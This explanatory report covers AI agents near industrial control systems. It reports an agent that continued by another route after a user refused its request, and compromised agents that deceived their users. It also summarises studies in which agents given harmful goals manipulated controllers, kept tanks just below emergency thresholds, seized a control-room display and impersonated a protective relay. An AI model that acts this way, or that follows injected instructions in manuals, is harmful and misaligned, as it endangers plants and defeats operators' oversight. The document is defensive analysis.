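A model drifts when conditions move away from those in its training data. If a plant starts making a thicker product, its pumps work harder and vibrate more. A model trained on data from the old product may treat the new vibration as a fault, or miss a real fault hidden in it. The change can be gradual, so operators may not notice it until a pump fails.

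A language model can also hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. An agent drafting a work order might state a pressure limit that appears in no manual, and the technician would see it in the same format as the correct figures. CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A model that takes several seconds to answer is also too slow to run a control loop that needs a correction every 50 milliseconds, even if its answers are right.

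In CISA's fictional business case, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing a failure could be much worse, because if the company has cut back its routine inspections, the generator may break down without warning.

Even an accurate agent can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 pumps every day, and on a typical day one is about to fail. If the agent flags 1% of the healthy pumps, it raises about ten false alarms for each real one, even if it never misses a failure. Each false alarm can lead the plant to stop a healthy pump, and operators may start to ignore the warnings. CISA therefore advises owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

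### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

When an agent works well, its users get less practice doing the work themselves. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI has missed. Staff may also misread its output or not know how to fix it.

Dependence on an agent makes other failures more serious. If operators discover that someone has tampered with the agent, the safe response is to disconnect it, but they will be tempted to leave it running if staff can no longer schedule maintenance or recognise a failing pump without it. CISA recommends a fallback to traditional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI. A manual fallback also needs enough people, because a crew that can run a process by hand for an hour may be exhausted after a day, and restoring a compromised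 system can take much longer.

### Theft of engineering data

An agent that cannot change anything in the plant may still need network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety documents to give good advice. CISA considers such data highly valuable to attackers and notes that its value lasts. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can replace in minutes, the pumps and controllers described in this data may stay in use for 20 years.

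Live temperature or flow readings lose value faster, though they can reveal how much a plant produces and when. If the owner or vendor trains a model on them, the model may retain some of that information for longer. CISA advises against giving sensitive data to models hosted by outside companies, which would rule out many commercial agents for the most sensitive documents.

### PLCBench

Access to a controller does not guarantee physical harm, because the control logic may overwrite a changed value or the process may recover. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could overcome these obstacles. The study connected four real programmable logic controllers (PLCs), commercial models from different makers, to four simulated processes, such as a water tank and a heating system, so the tests could not cause a real overflow or overheating.

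Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live readings. It had to find out how to communicate with the controller and which of its stored values affected the process. It had 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, it had to keep the process in a specified bad state, such as a tank more than 85% full, for 30 seconds. Software that the agent could not influence used the process records to determine the result.

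The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 15 times, Kimi K2.7 nine times, Sonnet 5 eight times and DeepSeek V4 Pro five times. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of them.

Most failures came at one of two stages. In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not keep the process in the bad state. Very few runs failed in between, and the agent could write to the controller in 141 of the 142 runs in which it could read from it.

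Zhou and colleagues deliberately left the controllers writable, so the last figure does not apply to every plant. But an agent connected directly to controllers like these can probably write to them, even if its job is only to read.

The agents also exploited gaps in the automatic protection. In the tank test, the agent's target level was 85%, but emergency recovery didn't start until 90%. The agent changed a relevant value in 34 runs and kept the level high in 25 of them. The protection prevented more extreme levels, but the tank could stay in a bad state just below the 90% threshold.

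Zhou and colleagues also repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed process data for the agents, and successes rose from 38 to 57. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. This supports CISA's concern about stolen plant data, although the agents had live readings, which may be more useful than an old stolen copy.

The study included no operators who could intervene, and its simulated processes cannot show whether real equipment would break. The agents also started with network access to the controller, and an outside attacker would first have to gain that access.

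### CritBench

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on digital substations, where networked devices protect and switch parts of the power grid. Of its 81 tasks, 30 used configuration files, 30 used recorded network traffic and 21 used live simulated equipment. A live task might require the agent to open a circuit breaker or change a protection setting. Software then checked whether the device's state had changed.

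Across all runs, GPT-5.1 solved 86.4% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano solved 43.3%, with Qwen3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5 mini in between. The agents were good at reading files but less reliable with live equipment, where they often tried to change read-only values.

Keppler and colleagues built tools that handled the industrial protocols for the agent, and compared runs with and without them. On live tasks, the tools raised GPT-5.1's score from 60.1% to 98.1% and Qwen3.5's from 25.5% to 82.4%. But the paper also reports that agents had low success rates on the most harmful live tasks, so the averages may hide large differences between tasks.

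CritBench used software in place of real protective devices, whose makers may add their own checks. Its scores also measure whether a setting inside a device changed, while PLCBench required a lasting effect on the process.

### Booz Allen's laboratory trials

Booz Allen's trials were closer to a real factory. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia had hundreds of IT and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The testers gave the models the network boundaries but no engineering documents or source code. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that the company used two leading, unnamed models. A person had to approve every use of a software weakness and every action that could have a physical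 effect.

The models achieved all eight of the company's objectives. In one trial, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model gained administrator rights over the robotic arm and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but would have needed much more time.

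One model found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices. The gateway was a possible confused deputy, because anyone who controlled it could send commands to those devices and change what operators saw on their screens. The model took over a control-room display, but Eurasia Review notes that nobody showed that false process data had deceived a real operator.

Firewalls and network barriers slowed or blocked some actions, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. Despite these defences, the models often found another method. The accounts do not give success rates for repeated attempts, so we cannot tell from the eight successes how reliable the models were.

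Booz Allen also chose the objectives and the laboratory, and nobody has independently repeated the trials. The company sells protection for industrial systems (Booz Allen, *OT Cybersecurity for Business*), so it benefits if these attacks worry plant owners. Its findings are still plausible, because PLCBench independently found that agents can work out how to manipulate unfamiliar controllers.

### If an attacker hijacks a legitimate agent

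In all three tests, the agents received a harmful goal directly from the people running the test. An attacker who wants to use a plant's own agent must first take control of it. The chance of harm by this route has two parts:

P(harm) = P(hijack) × P(harm if hijacked)

PLCBench, CritBench and Booz Allen's trials provide evidence only about the second part. They did not measure how often malicious text in a manual or work order would make a legitimate agent act against its plant.

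A hijacked legitimate agent may have advantages over the agents in the tests. It may already have valid credentials and the names of the equipment, so it could skip work that many PLCBench runs failed at. When Zhou and colleagues had every process use the same common connection, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the four real controllers. Its owner may also have given it tools like those that raised the CritBench scores. Security staff may see nothing odd in its traffic, because it contacts the same machines every day.

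A hijacked agent may also have much less freedom than the PLCBench agents, which could write and run their own programs. GPT 5.5's successful runs took a median of 38 actions. A maintenance agent with three fixed functions could not carry out most of those actions, and an instruction hidden in a manual might not keep it working towards the attacker's goal for that long. But if one of its functions changes set points directly, a single call could be enough to achieve that goal.

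The danger depends heavily on which systems the agent can access. An agent that works on an exported copy of the plant's data cannot send a command to a PLC, even if an attacker controls the agent completely, but it can still leak the data or give bad advice. An agent with a direct connection to old controllers could do far more than its owner intended.

### Incidents so far

Attackers have caused physical damage at industrial sites. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. They also shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

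In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported an intrusion in which an attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a possible route to industrial equipment, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

In all of these cases, the attackers came from outside. Neither CISA's guidance nor the accounts of the 2026 trials and attacks describe a deployed industrial agent that was hijacked or that caused physical harm by its own mistake. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because many still only make recommendations. If an operator follows bad advice and a pump fails, investigators may also attribute the failure to a worn bearing or human error without mentioning the agent.

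## Which designs are acceptable for agents near industrial equipment?

How much harm an industrial agent can do depends largely on the authority the plant gives it. With the least authority, an agent only reads data that the plant has exported. With increasing authority, it could advise an operator, propose changes for someone to approve, adjust set points within fixed bounds, or control equipment directly. The recommendations in CISA's December 2025 guidance fit this scale, although CISA does not rank designs this way.

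| Authority | Example | What CISA supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reads exported data | Looks for wear in a copy of the pump readings | Preferred, if the agent has no standing access to the plant |
| Advises an operator | Recommends stopping pump 7 on Tuesday | Acceptable, with logs and staff who can check the advice |
| Proposes a change | Prepares a new pump speed for an engineer to accept or reject | Acceptable, through the plant's existing change process |
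| Adjusts set points within bounds | Moves a tank's target level between 40% and 60% | Caution, with safe limits, chances for people to step in and a fallback |
| Controls equipment directly | Opens valves and starts motors | Limited use, unless a person is involved in the decisions |

Some plants need no agent. CISA advises owners to consider established technology first. For example, a fixed vibration alarm on each pump may catch most failures without adding a new system to secure.

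### AI at each level of the plant

CISA also lists uses of AI for each level of the Purdue model.

| Level | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some modern PLCs detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: one process or line | Predictive models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
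| 3: whole site | Predictive models forecast maintenance needs, and other systems give operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Agents and language models improve workflows, and other AI analyses plant and office data together |

These are examples of established and possible uses, and listing a use here does not make it acceptable. An agent's level also does not determine its authority. A small model inside a PLC sits next to the equipment, but it does one narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly. An agent on the business network could open a valve if someone connected it to the PLC.

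CISA's warning that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" applies at every level, but staff may not recognise which decisions affect safety. Drafting a work order is usually harmless. But if a pump that moves flammable liquid has a hot bearing, deciding that the repair can wait until Friday is a safety decision, even though it looks like scheduling.

### Sending data out of the plant

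In a push-based architecture, the plant sends data out of the industrial network, so the AI system doesn't need standing access to that network. CISA suggests exporting only the features or summaries the AI needs. A maintenance agent might need each pump's highest vibration per hour but not the full recording, and sending only that figure leaves less for an attacker to steal.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, explains how to build such connections. ASD's ACSC (2026), one of the partners, published it on 15 January. The document recommends a buffer zone between the plant and the business network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ). This separate network segment holds the systems that exchange data with the outside. A pump reading could reach the maintenance agent as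 follows.

1. The historian inside the plant records the reading.
2. The historian sends a copy to a second historian in the buffer zone. The plant opens this connection itself, so its firewall does not have to accept connections from outside.
3. The agent, on the business network, requests the reading from the second historian with its own credentials.
4. The agent writes a recommendation in the maintenance system, where an engineer reads it.

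The agent has no connection for sending commands to the plant, so an attacker who takes it over can at most use it to leak data or give a misleading recommendation.

A connection that the plant opens may still carry data in both directions, because many network protocols let the other end reply. An attacker who controlled the second historian could use a reply to exploit a flaw in the first. The plant can prevent this with a protocol that needs no replies and a firewall that blocks incoming data. For high-risk sites, NCSC suggests hardware such as a data diode, which is physically built to pass data in only one direction, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting.

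A diode controls only the direction of data. It does not check whether a reading is true or whether the plant should be exporting it. NCSC advises against using two diodes, one in each direction, with software on the plant's side to process untrusted content. That arrangement gives hostile data a path into the plant.

One-way transfer also makes an agent less useful. If the agent detects an odd vibration in a pump, it cannot request more data from the plant. An engineer has to set up another export, or a technician has to inspect the pump.

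When an outsider needs to reach equipment, such as a vendor's engineer repairing a controller remotely, NCSC recommends a brokered connection. The engineer connects to a system in the buffer zone that checks their identity and relays the session to the controller. The plant can limit this access to the agreed repair time and record the session.

An agent could use a broker too, but the broker would have to restrict which commands it relayed as well as check the agent's identity, because a hijacked agent could still have valid credentials. NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment, so a maintenance agent should not be able to send commands through a broker at all.

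### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, regardless of its level in the Purdue model. Conduits are the controlled communication paths between zones. NCSC recommends using zones and conduits to decide where trust boundaries should be.

A plant might put the maintenance agent, the second historian, the controllers and the safety instrumented system in four separate zones. It would allow a conduit between the agent and the second historian, but none between the agent and the controllers.

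IEC 62443 also defines four security levels, according to the kind of attack a zone should withstand.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and industrial skills |
| 4 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, industrial skills and strong motivation |

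The owner sets a target level for each zone and compares it with the level that the zone's protections achieve. AI may make some of these targets out of date. In PLCBench and Booz Allen's trials, AI models worked out how to manipulate unfamiliar controllers, so an attacker with only general skills may now get from AI some of the industrial knowledge expected of attackers at level 3. An owner who chose level 2 because few criminals understood the plant's controllers should review that decision.

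### Zero trust and old equipment

Zones do little to stop an attacker from moving between devices in the same zone. Zero trust would require a check on each request even within a zone, but many old devices cannot perform one. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, concludes that applying office-style zero trust across OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible".

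Even an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline. Adding encryption can also stop communication when a certificate expires. CISA considers digital signatures generally safer. They show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but leave the message readable, so an expired certificate doesn't have to stop the plant.

The plant can put protection around old equipment instead. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer in the buffer zone that serves as the only entry point for remote access. The jump host adds a login to a network whose devices have none. NCSC describes firewalls that inspect industrial commands and can tell a request to read a value from a request to change it. With one of these, the plant could let an agent read a pump's speed but not change it. Such a firewall would have helped in PLCBench, where agents that could read from a controller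 could almost always write to it.

NCSC treats obsolete devices as untrusted and regards barriers around them as temporary protection until the owner can replace the devices. CISA warns that people can misconfigure these barriers or connect networks that should be separate. If an agent has permission to change a pump's speed, a firewall cannot check whether a particular change is sensible.

Security must not lock out an operator in an emergency, so plants may keep "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual controls. NCSC recommends that any attempt to use one should trigger the security team's most serious alarm. An agent should never have access to such an account.

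In November 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance that sets out 84 minimum and 21 advanced zero trust activities for operational technology (OT), according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Security Agency followed in late 2026 with zero trust guidance, in which it also warns of new risks from adding AI to OT. Both documents mainly address military and national security systems.

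### Advice and proposals

An agent that only gives advice needs no access to the controls, but staff must be able to tell when its advice goes wrong. In CISA's example of a maintenance system, staff log the AI's inputs and outputs and use simple statistics to flag unusual recommendations. If the agent normally recommends two hours of downtime a week and suddenly recommends 40, the software flags the change whether an attacker, a faulty sensor or drift caused it. The logs should also distinguish the agent from human users and other machines.

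When an agent proposes a change, ordinary software can apply it as soon as an engineer approves it. The approval should cover one exact change, such as lowering pump 3 from 60% to 55% of full speed before 4 pm. The software should take the new speed from the approved record, so the agent cannot alter it after approval. It should also check that conditions are still suitable, because a speed that was safe at 2 pm may be dangerous at 3.30 pm if another pump has stopped.

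CISA suggests sending AI recommendations through the plant's existing change process. In the zero trust guide, CISA describes a thorough process as including engineering, safety and operational reviews, with a full backup before and after the change. That is a lot of work for a small change in pump speed, so engineers might review a range of speeds once and let operators approve changes within that range.

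A proposal should also explain how to undo the change, as Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania says of industrial networks in ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*. He notes that some critical sites require a second expert to check changes made by people, and he wants similar control over AI.

### Set points within fixed bounds

Some adjustments are too frequent for a person to approve each one. Suppose an agent saves money by changing a water tank's target level as electricity prices rise and fall. The PLC could accept only targets between 40% and 60%, limit changes to two percentage points every ten minutes, and return to 50% if it receives no valid instruction for half an hour. The agent must have no way to change these limits.

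CISA supports several parts of this design, including safe operating bounds and a return to conventional automation when the AI performs badly. It also recommends testing AI outside production first, and later with real hardware. But it urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, and advises limiting such control when no person is in the loop. The guidance therefore does not rule out bounded adjustments, but it hardly encourages them.

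Limits on individual settings do not guarantee a safe process. An agent could set a tank's inlet pump to its highest permitted speed and its outlet pump to its lowest, a combination that nobody tested. In PLCBench, agents kept a tank too full without triggering its emergency recovery. Engineers therefore also need to limit the physical result, such as the water level, and measure it with a sensor that the agent cannot influence.

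### Why the safety system must stay independent

If an agent controls equipment directly, the plant needs protection that works even if every command the agent sends is wrong. In a plant with dangerous processes, the safety instrumented system provides this protection.

Suppose the ordinary controls let a tank fill too far once in ten years, and the safety system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. That estimate no longer holds if an agent can change both systems, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can overfill the tank and disable the safety system at the same time.

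CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems to keep attackers away from critical safety mechanisms. An agent should therefore have no write access to the safety controllers, no login to the computer that programs them, and no authority to change a safety limit or approve a bypass. It can still receive a one-way copy of the safety controllers' alarms.

Malware has already targeted a safety system, in the Trisis case that CISA mentions. Help Net Security reports that in one of Booz Allen's trials, a model found a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers when it senses an electrical fault, sending a network request that nothing answered. The model found a way to impersonate the missing device, which under the right conditions might have let it take control of the relay. CISA suggests that if a plant detects a compromise on its safety network, shutting down the process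 can limit the damage to lost money.

An invented example shows when a plant needs automatic protection. A tank has 2 cubic metres of space left above its high alarm and fills at 0.4 cubic metres a minute. After the alarm sounds, the time until it overflows is:

2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 minutes

The plant allows an operator 10 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act. By then, 4 cubic metres will have flowed in, and 2 of them will have spilled.

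Engineers could lower the alarm so that 4 cubic metres remain above it, or halve the filling rate. Either change would give the operator 10 minutes, with no margin. If they can't give the operator more time than that, the tank needs an automatic trip, in which a separate level sensor closes the inlet valve. If the valve takes 30 seconds to close, another 0.2 cubic metres will flow in, so the trip must act while the tank still has more space than that.

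An agent could also react to an overfilling tank within seconds, but it may have caused the overfilling or rely on the same faulty sensor as the ordinary controls. The trip depends on neither the agent nor that sensor. The agent is more useful earlier, because a forecast that the tank will reach its alarm in an hour would give the operator plenty of time to act.

### What one error in 100 means

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable a protection such as the trip must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four levels. If a plant needs the protection no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For protection needed more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

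| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A model that errs once in 100 decisions could fall well short of SIL 1 in continuous control, although its error rate seems to put it on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the tank needed protection once a year, the model would fail to protect it about once a century. But a model in continuous control that made one decision a minute would average 0.6 errors an hour. Even if only one error in 1,000 were dangerous, that would be 0.0006 dangerous failures an hour, 60 times the maximum for SIL 1.

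A low error rate is not enough to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL), because the standard also requires evidence that the developers controlled design faults. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. Proving reliability through testing alone would be slow. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, and they may have to start again when the model changes.

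An attacker makes the error rate even less informative, because it is an average over the inputs that the model normally receives:

error rate = Σ P(x) × E(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and E(x) is the chance that the model errs on it. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely inputs, and the model always errs on 100 of them and never on the rest, so its error rate is 1%. If an attacker finds one of those 100 inputs and reproduces it with a false sensor reading or a misleading note, the model errs every time, because the attacker has changed P(x) while E(x) stays the same.

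A second copy of the model would add little protection because both copies are likely to err on the same inputs. Two devices that each fail once in 100 times would both fail only once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent.

### Checking a proposal before acting on it

Researchers are testing systems in which other software checks an agent's proposals before they take effect. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tests one such system on recorded data from an experimental water-treatment plant. The system first forecasts a tank's water level. If it predicts a peak above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank. Fixed rules reject proposals that would add water or exceed the equipment's limits. The system then estimates how each remaining proposal would change the forecast and chooses the one with the lowest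 peak. If none would help, it takes no action and keeps monitoring.

In 15 simulated trials, the system forecast a level above 1,000 mm eight times, and in five of those cases it found a proposal that brought the forecast below that limit. With an older type of forecasting model, it forecast four such levels and brought all four below the limit. With a third type, it succeeded in two cases out of six. Gopali and colleagues count these results as five, four and two successes out of 15 and conclude that their own version performed best. But the three versions predicted different numbers of overflows, so the comparison does not show which would protect a tank best.

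No water moved in any of the trials, and the system used its own forecasts to judge whether it had succeeded. Gopali and colleagues also describe two of their three types of attack as biased or corrupted sensor readings, and two of the five successes came from trials of these types. In a real plant, the water in those cases might not have risen at all, and draining the tank would then have been wrong.

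The language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, but the system never chose such a proposal. Gopali and colleagues credit the forecasting model for this, although the simple rule against adding water would have been enough to block those proposals. A complete cycle took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, which is fast enough for many tanks but too slow for fast-moving machinery.

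*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules determine the final choice of security measures. The system defends gateways, the small computers that connect sensors and other devices to a network, and does not control a plant. Language models propose combinations of ten measures, such as blocking a sender or dividing the network. Ordinary software then rejects combinations that conflict or would need more time, energy or computing power than the gateway has.

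In tests of 500 and 1,000 decisions with replayed attack traffic, the system never activated a conflicting combination. The rules were meant to prevent conflicts, so the result mainly confirms that they worked. It does not show that the system chose the right defence. In a plant, similar rules could limit an agent to approved commands, but engineers would still have to work out when each command is safe.

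### What vendors offer

Some vendors plan to give their agents more authority. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced they were developing agents for industrial operations. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, the first uses will be control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation. The companies designed the agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions" and intend to keep staff in control of critical decisions. A buyer should ask which actions the agents can start themselves, who decides which decisions are critical, and whether the plant can prevent the agents from starting actions.

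Other uses are more cautious. Chemical Processing also describes a partnership between Seeq and Applied Computing, whose AI will at first help engineers investigate anomalies. Lindfors told ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval.

Security tools are somewhat more autonomous. In a 2026 survey by the industrial company Honeywell, 72% of respondents said they used AI to detect threats in operational technology, but only 23% said it worked autonomously, according to Trend's *Honeywell*. The survey covers threat detection, so it does not show how often AI controls equipment.

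### The case for more autonomy

Speed is a strong argument for letting agents act alone. Help Net Security notes that an intrusion like the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's trials leaves people almost no time to respond. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that uses six counts of network traffic to decide whether to reboot a live process. Supporters could add that ordinary automation already acts without asking anyone, and that tired operators make mistakes too.

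Ordinary automation follows fixed logic that engineers can test, while an agent can respond in ways nobody expected. If an agent can reboot a process, attackers could disrupt the plant by sending suspicious traffic until it does. Many fast responses don't need an agent. For example, a fixed rule can cut the link to the business network when a particular alarm sounds, provided the plant can run without that link. NCSC recommends planning and testing this kind of isolation in advance.

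Lindfors suggests giving AI more authority in stages. It would start with only those tasks whose possible harm people can control, and get more freedom as it proved reliable. This makes sense for network settings, which software could restore automatically after a mistake. It is less convincing for a chemical process, where reversing a command may not undo the harm. Months without an accident are also weak evidence of how the agent would behave under attack.

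A plant that gives an agent control must be able to run without the agent. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents believed their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Conventional automation is therefore a more realistic fallback than manual control for most plants, and they need to keep it installed and tested.

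These objections are weaker where a failure would do little harm. An agent could reasonably control a warehouse's heating within limits set by an ordinary thermostat, since the worst likely result is a few hours of discomfort. If a reactor can overheat within a minute, an agent might still advise its operators on energy use, but the emergency shutdown must work without the agent.

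## How well does human approval work in each setting?

Many agents pause before a serious action and ask a person to approve it. This protects a company only if that person would refuse a harmful request. The reviewer therefore has to see the action the agent will actually take, understand its effect, and have the time and incentive to refuse.

Ordinary approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that mishandled files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. Approval also depends on the reviewer's interests, which are easier to overlook. An employee wants the task finished, a dishonest customer wants the money, and a plant operator may be standing near the equipment when something goes wrong.

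### Employees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Users were more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. A high acceptance rate does not prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would have accepted them too.

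Anthropic also tested carelessness more directly, by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving, and an employee protecting a real customer database might well do better. But the testers had equally little to lose throughout the session, so low stakes do not explain why they refused less often after many prompts.

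Some users stop reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. These are reports of failures, so they do not show how often approval works.

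Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A company therefore needs to block the effect the employee refused, however the agent tries to achieve it.

### One harmful request in 4,000

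Suppose an employee reviews 200 requests each working day and one request in 4,000 is harmful. The employee meets a harmful one about every:

4,000 ÷ 200 = 20 working days

The employee sees 3,999 harmless requests between one harmful request and the next, and is right to approve each of them, which makes it hard to stay suspicious. In a year of 250 working days, the employee sees 12 or 13 harmful requests. An employee who refused 13.6% of them would stop one or two and approve about 11.

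Careful review also takes time. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who could read the full history of a task took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision. At that pace, reviewing 200 requests a day would take more than two hours, which could cancel out much of the time the agent saves.

Sending a reviewer fewer requests would not help if the agent can talk them into approving. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people in nine scenarios, including healthcare and software development, in which a compromised agent tried to deceive its user. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more susceptible than other people, so a company cannot assume that a lawyer will notice when an AI legal assistant is deceiving them.

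### Customers

Customers who confirm an order can catch mistakes about things they know well, such as the delivery address, but they are less reliable at stopping an agent that does more than they asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

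People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions. A different group, who reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, blocked 53.9%. The model allowed some actions without review but referred all seven of these, so a participant approved each one that went ahead.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

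Some approvals were reasonable. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which may have been helpful even though nobody had requested it. The participants were also spending imaginary money. Still, people in all three groups felt highly in control, including those whose rules blocked the least.

Asking the customer to confirm a request doesn't protect the company from a dishonest customer, who will confirm a false claim. The request has to go to someone who would be harmed by approving it, such as the real owner of an Instagram account that a thief wants to reset.

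A company can also have its own staff approve refunds, but checking 1,000 a day at 30 seconds each would take one employee more than eight hours, and that employee would tire just as the coding testers apparently did. It makes more sense to send staff only the unusual claims.

### Plant operators

Operators have strong reasons to refuse a dangerous command, and their training helps them recognise one. What they often lack is spare attention.

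Under ISA-18.2, a standard for managing industrial alarms, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about two is the most that is manageable. EEMUA 191, a British guide, also uses one every ten minutes as its benchmark for normal running. An agent that sent an operator 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift would average about four every ten minutes, twice the manageable maximum, without counting any real alarms. These benchmarks are for alarms, but approval requests take the same operator's attention and may need more thought.

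CISA warns that alarm errors from AI add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. Its fictional generator project requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them. The same requirements make sense for approval requests.

Even an attentive operator may not have enough time to respond, as with the tank that overflows five minutes after its alarm. The automatic trip should therefore handle emergencies. Requests for optional changes should be held until a quiet period and expire if nobody answers.

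None of the experiments above took place in a control room, so their failure rates may not apply to trained operators. According to CISA, human involvement also keeps operators in practice for an emergency, a benefit these experiments did not measure.

### Where the remedies fit

| Remedy | Internal agent | Customer-facing agent | Industrial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only about irreversible actions | Outside messages, permanent deletions, new commitments | Purchases and account changes | Changes outside a range that engineers have approved |
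| Showing the effect | The recipient, the data and its origin | The item, price and address | The present value, the new value and the expected result |
| A second reviewer | Large payments and contracts | Unusual claims, reviewed by staff | Critical changes, reviewed by another engineer |
| Automated review | Frequent and varied actions | Suspicious patterns across many requests | Blocking proposals, but never authorising them |
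| Delay with undo | Outgoing mail and deleted files | New email addresses and bank details | Settings that act slowly and do no lasting harm |
| Limits that need no approval | Folders, recipients and spending | Refund caps and identity checks | Safe ranges and independent trips |

### Asking less often

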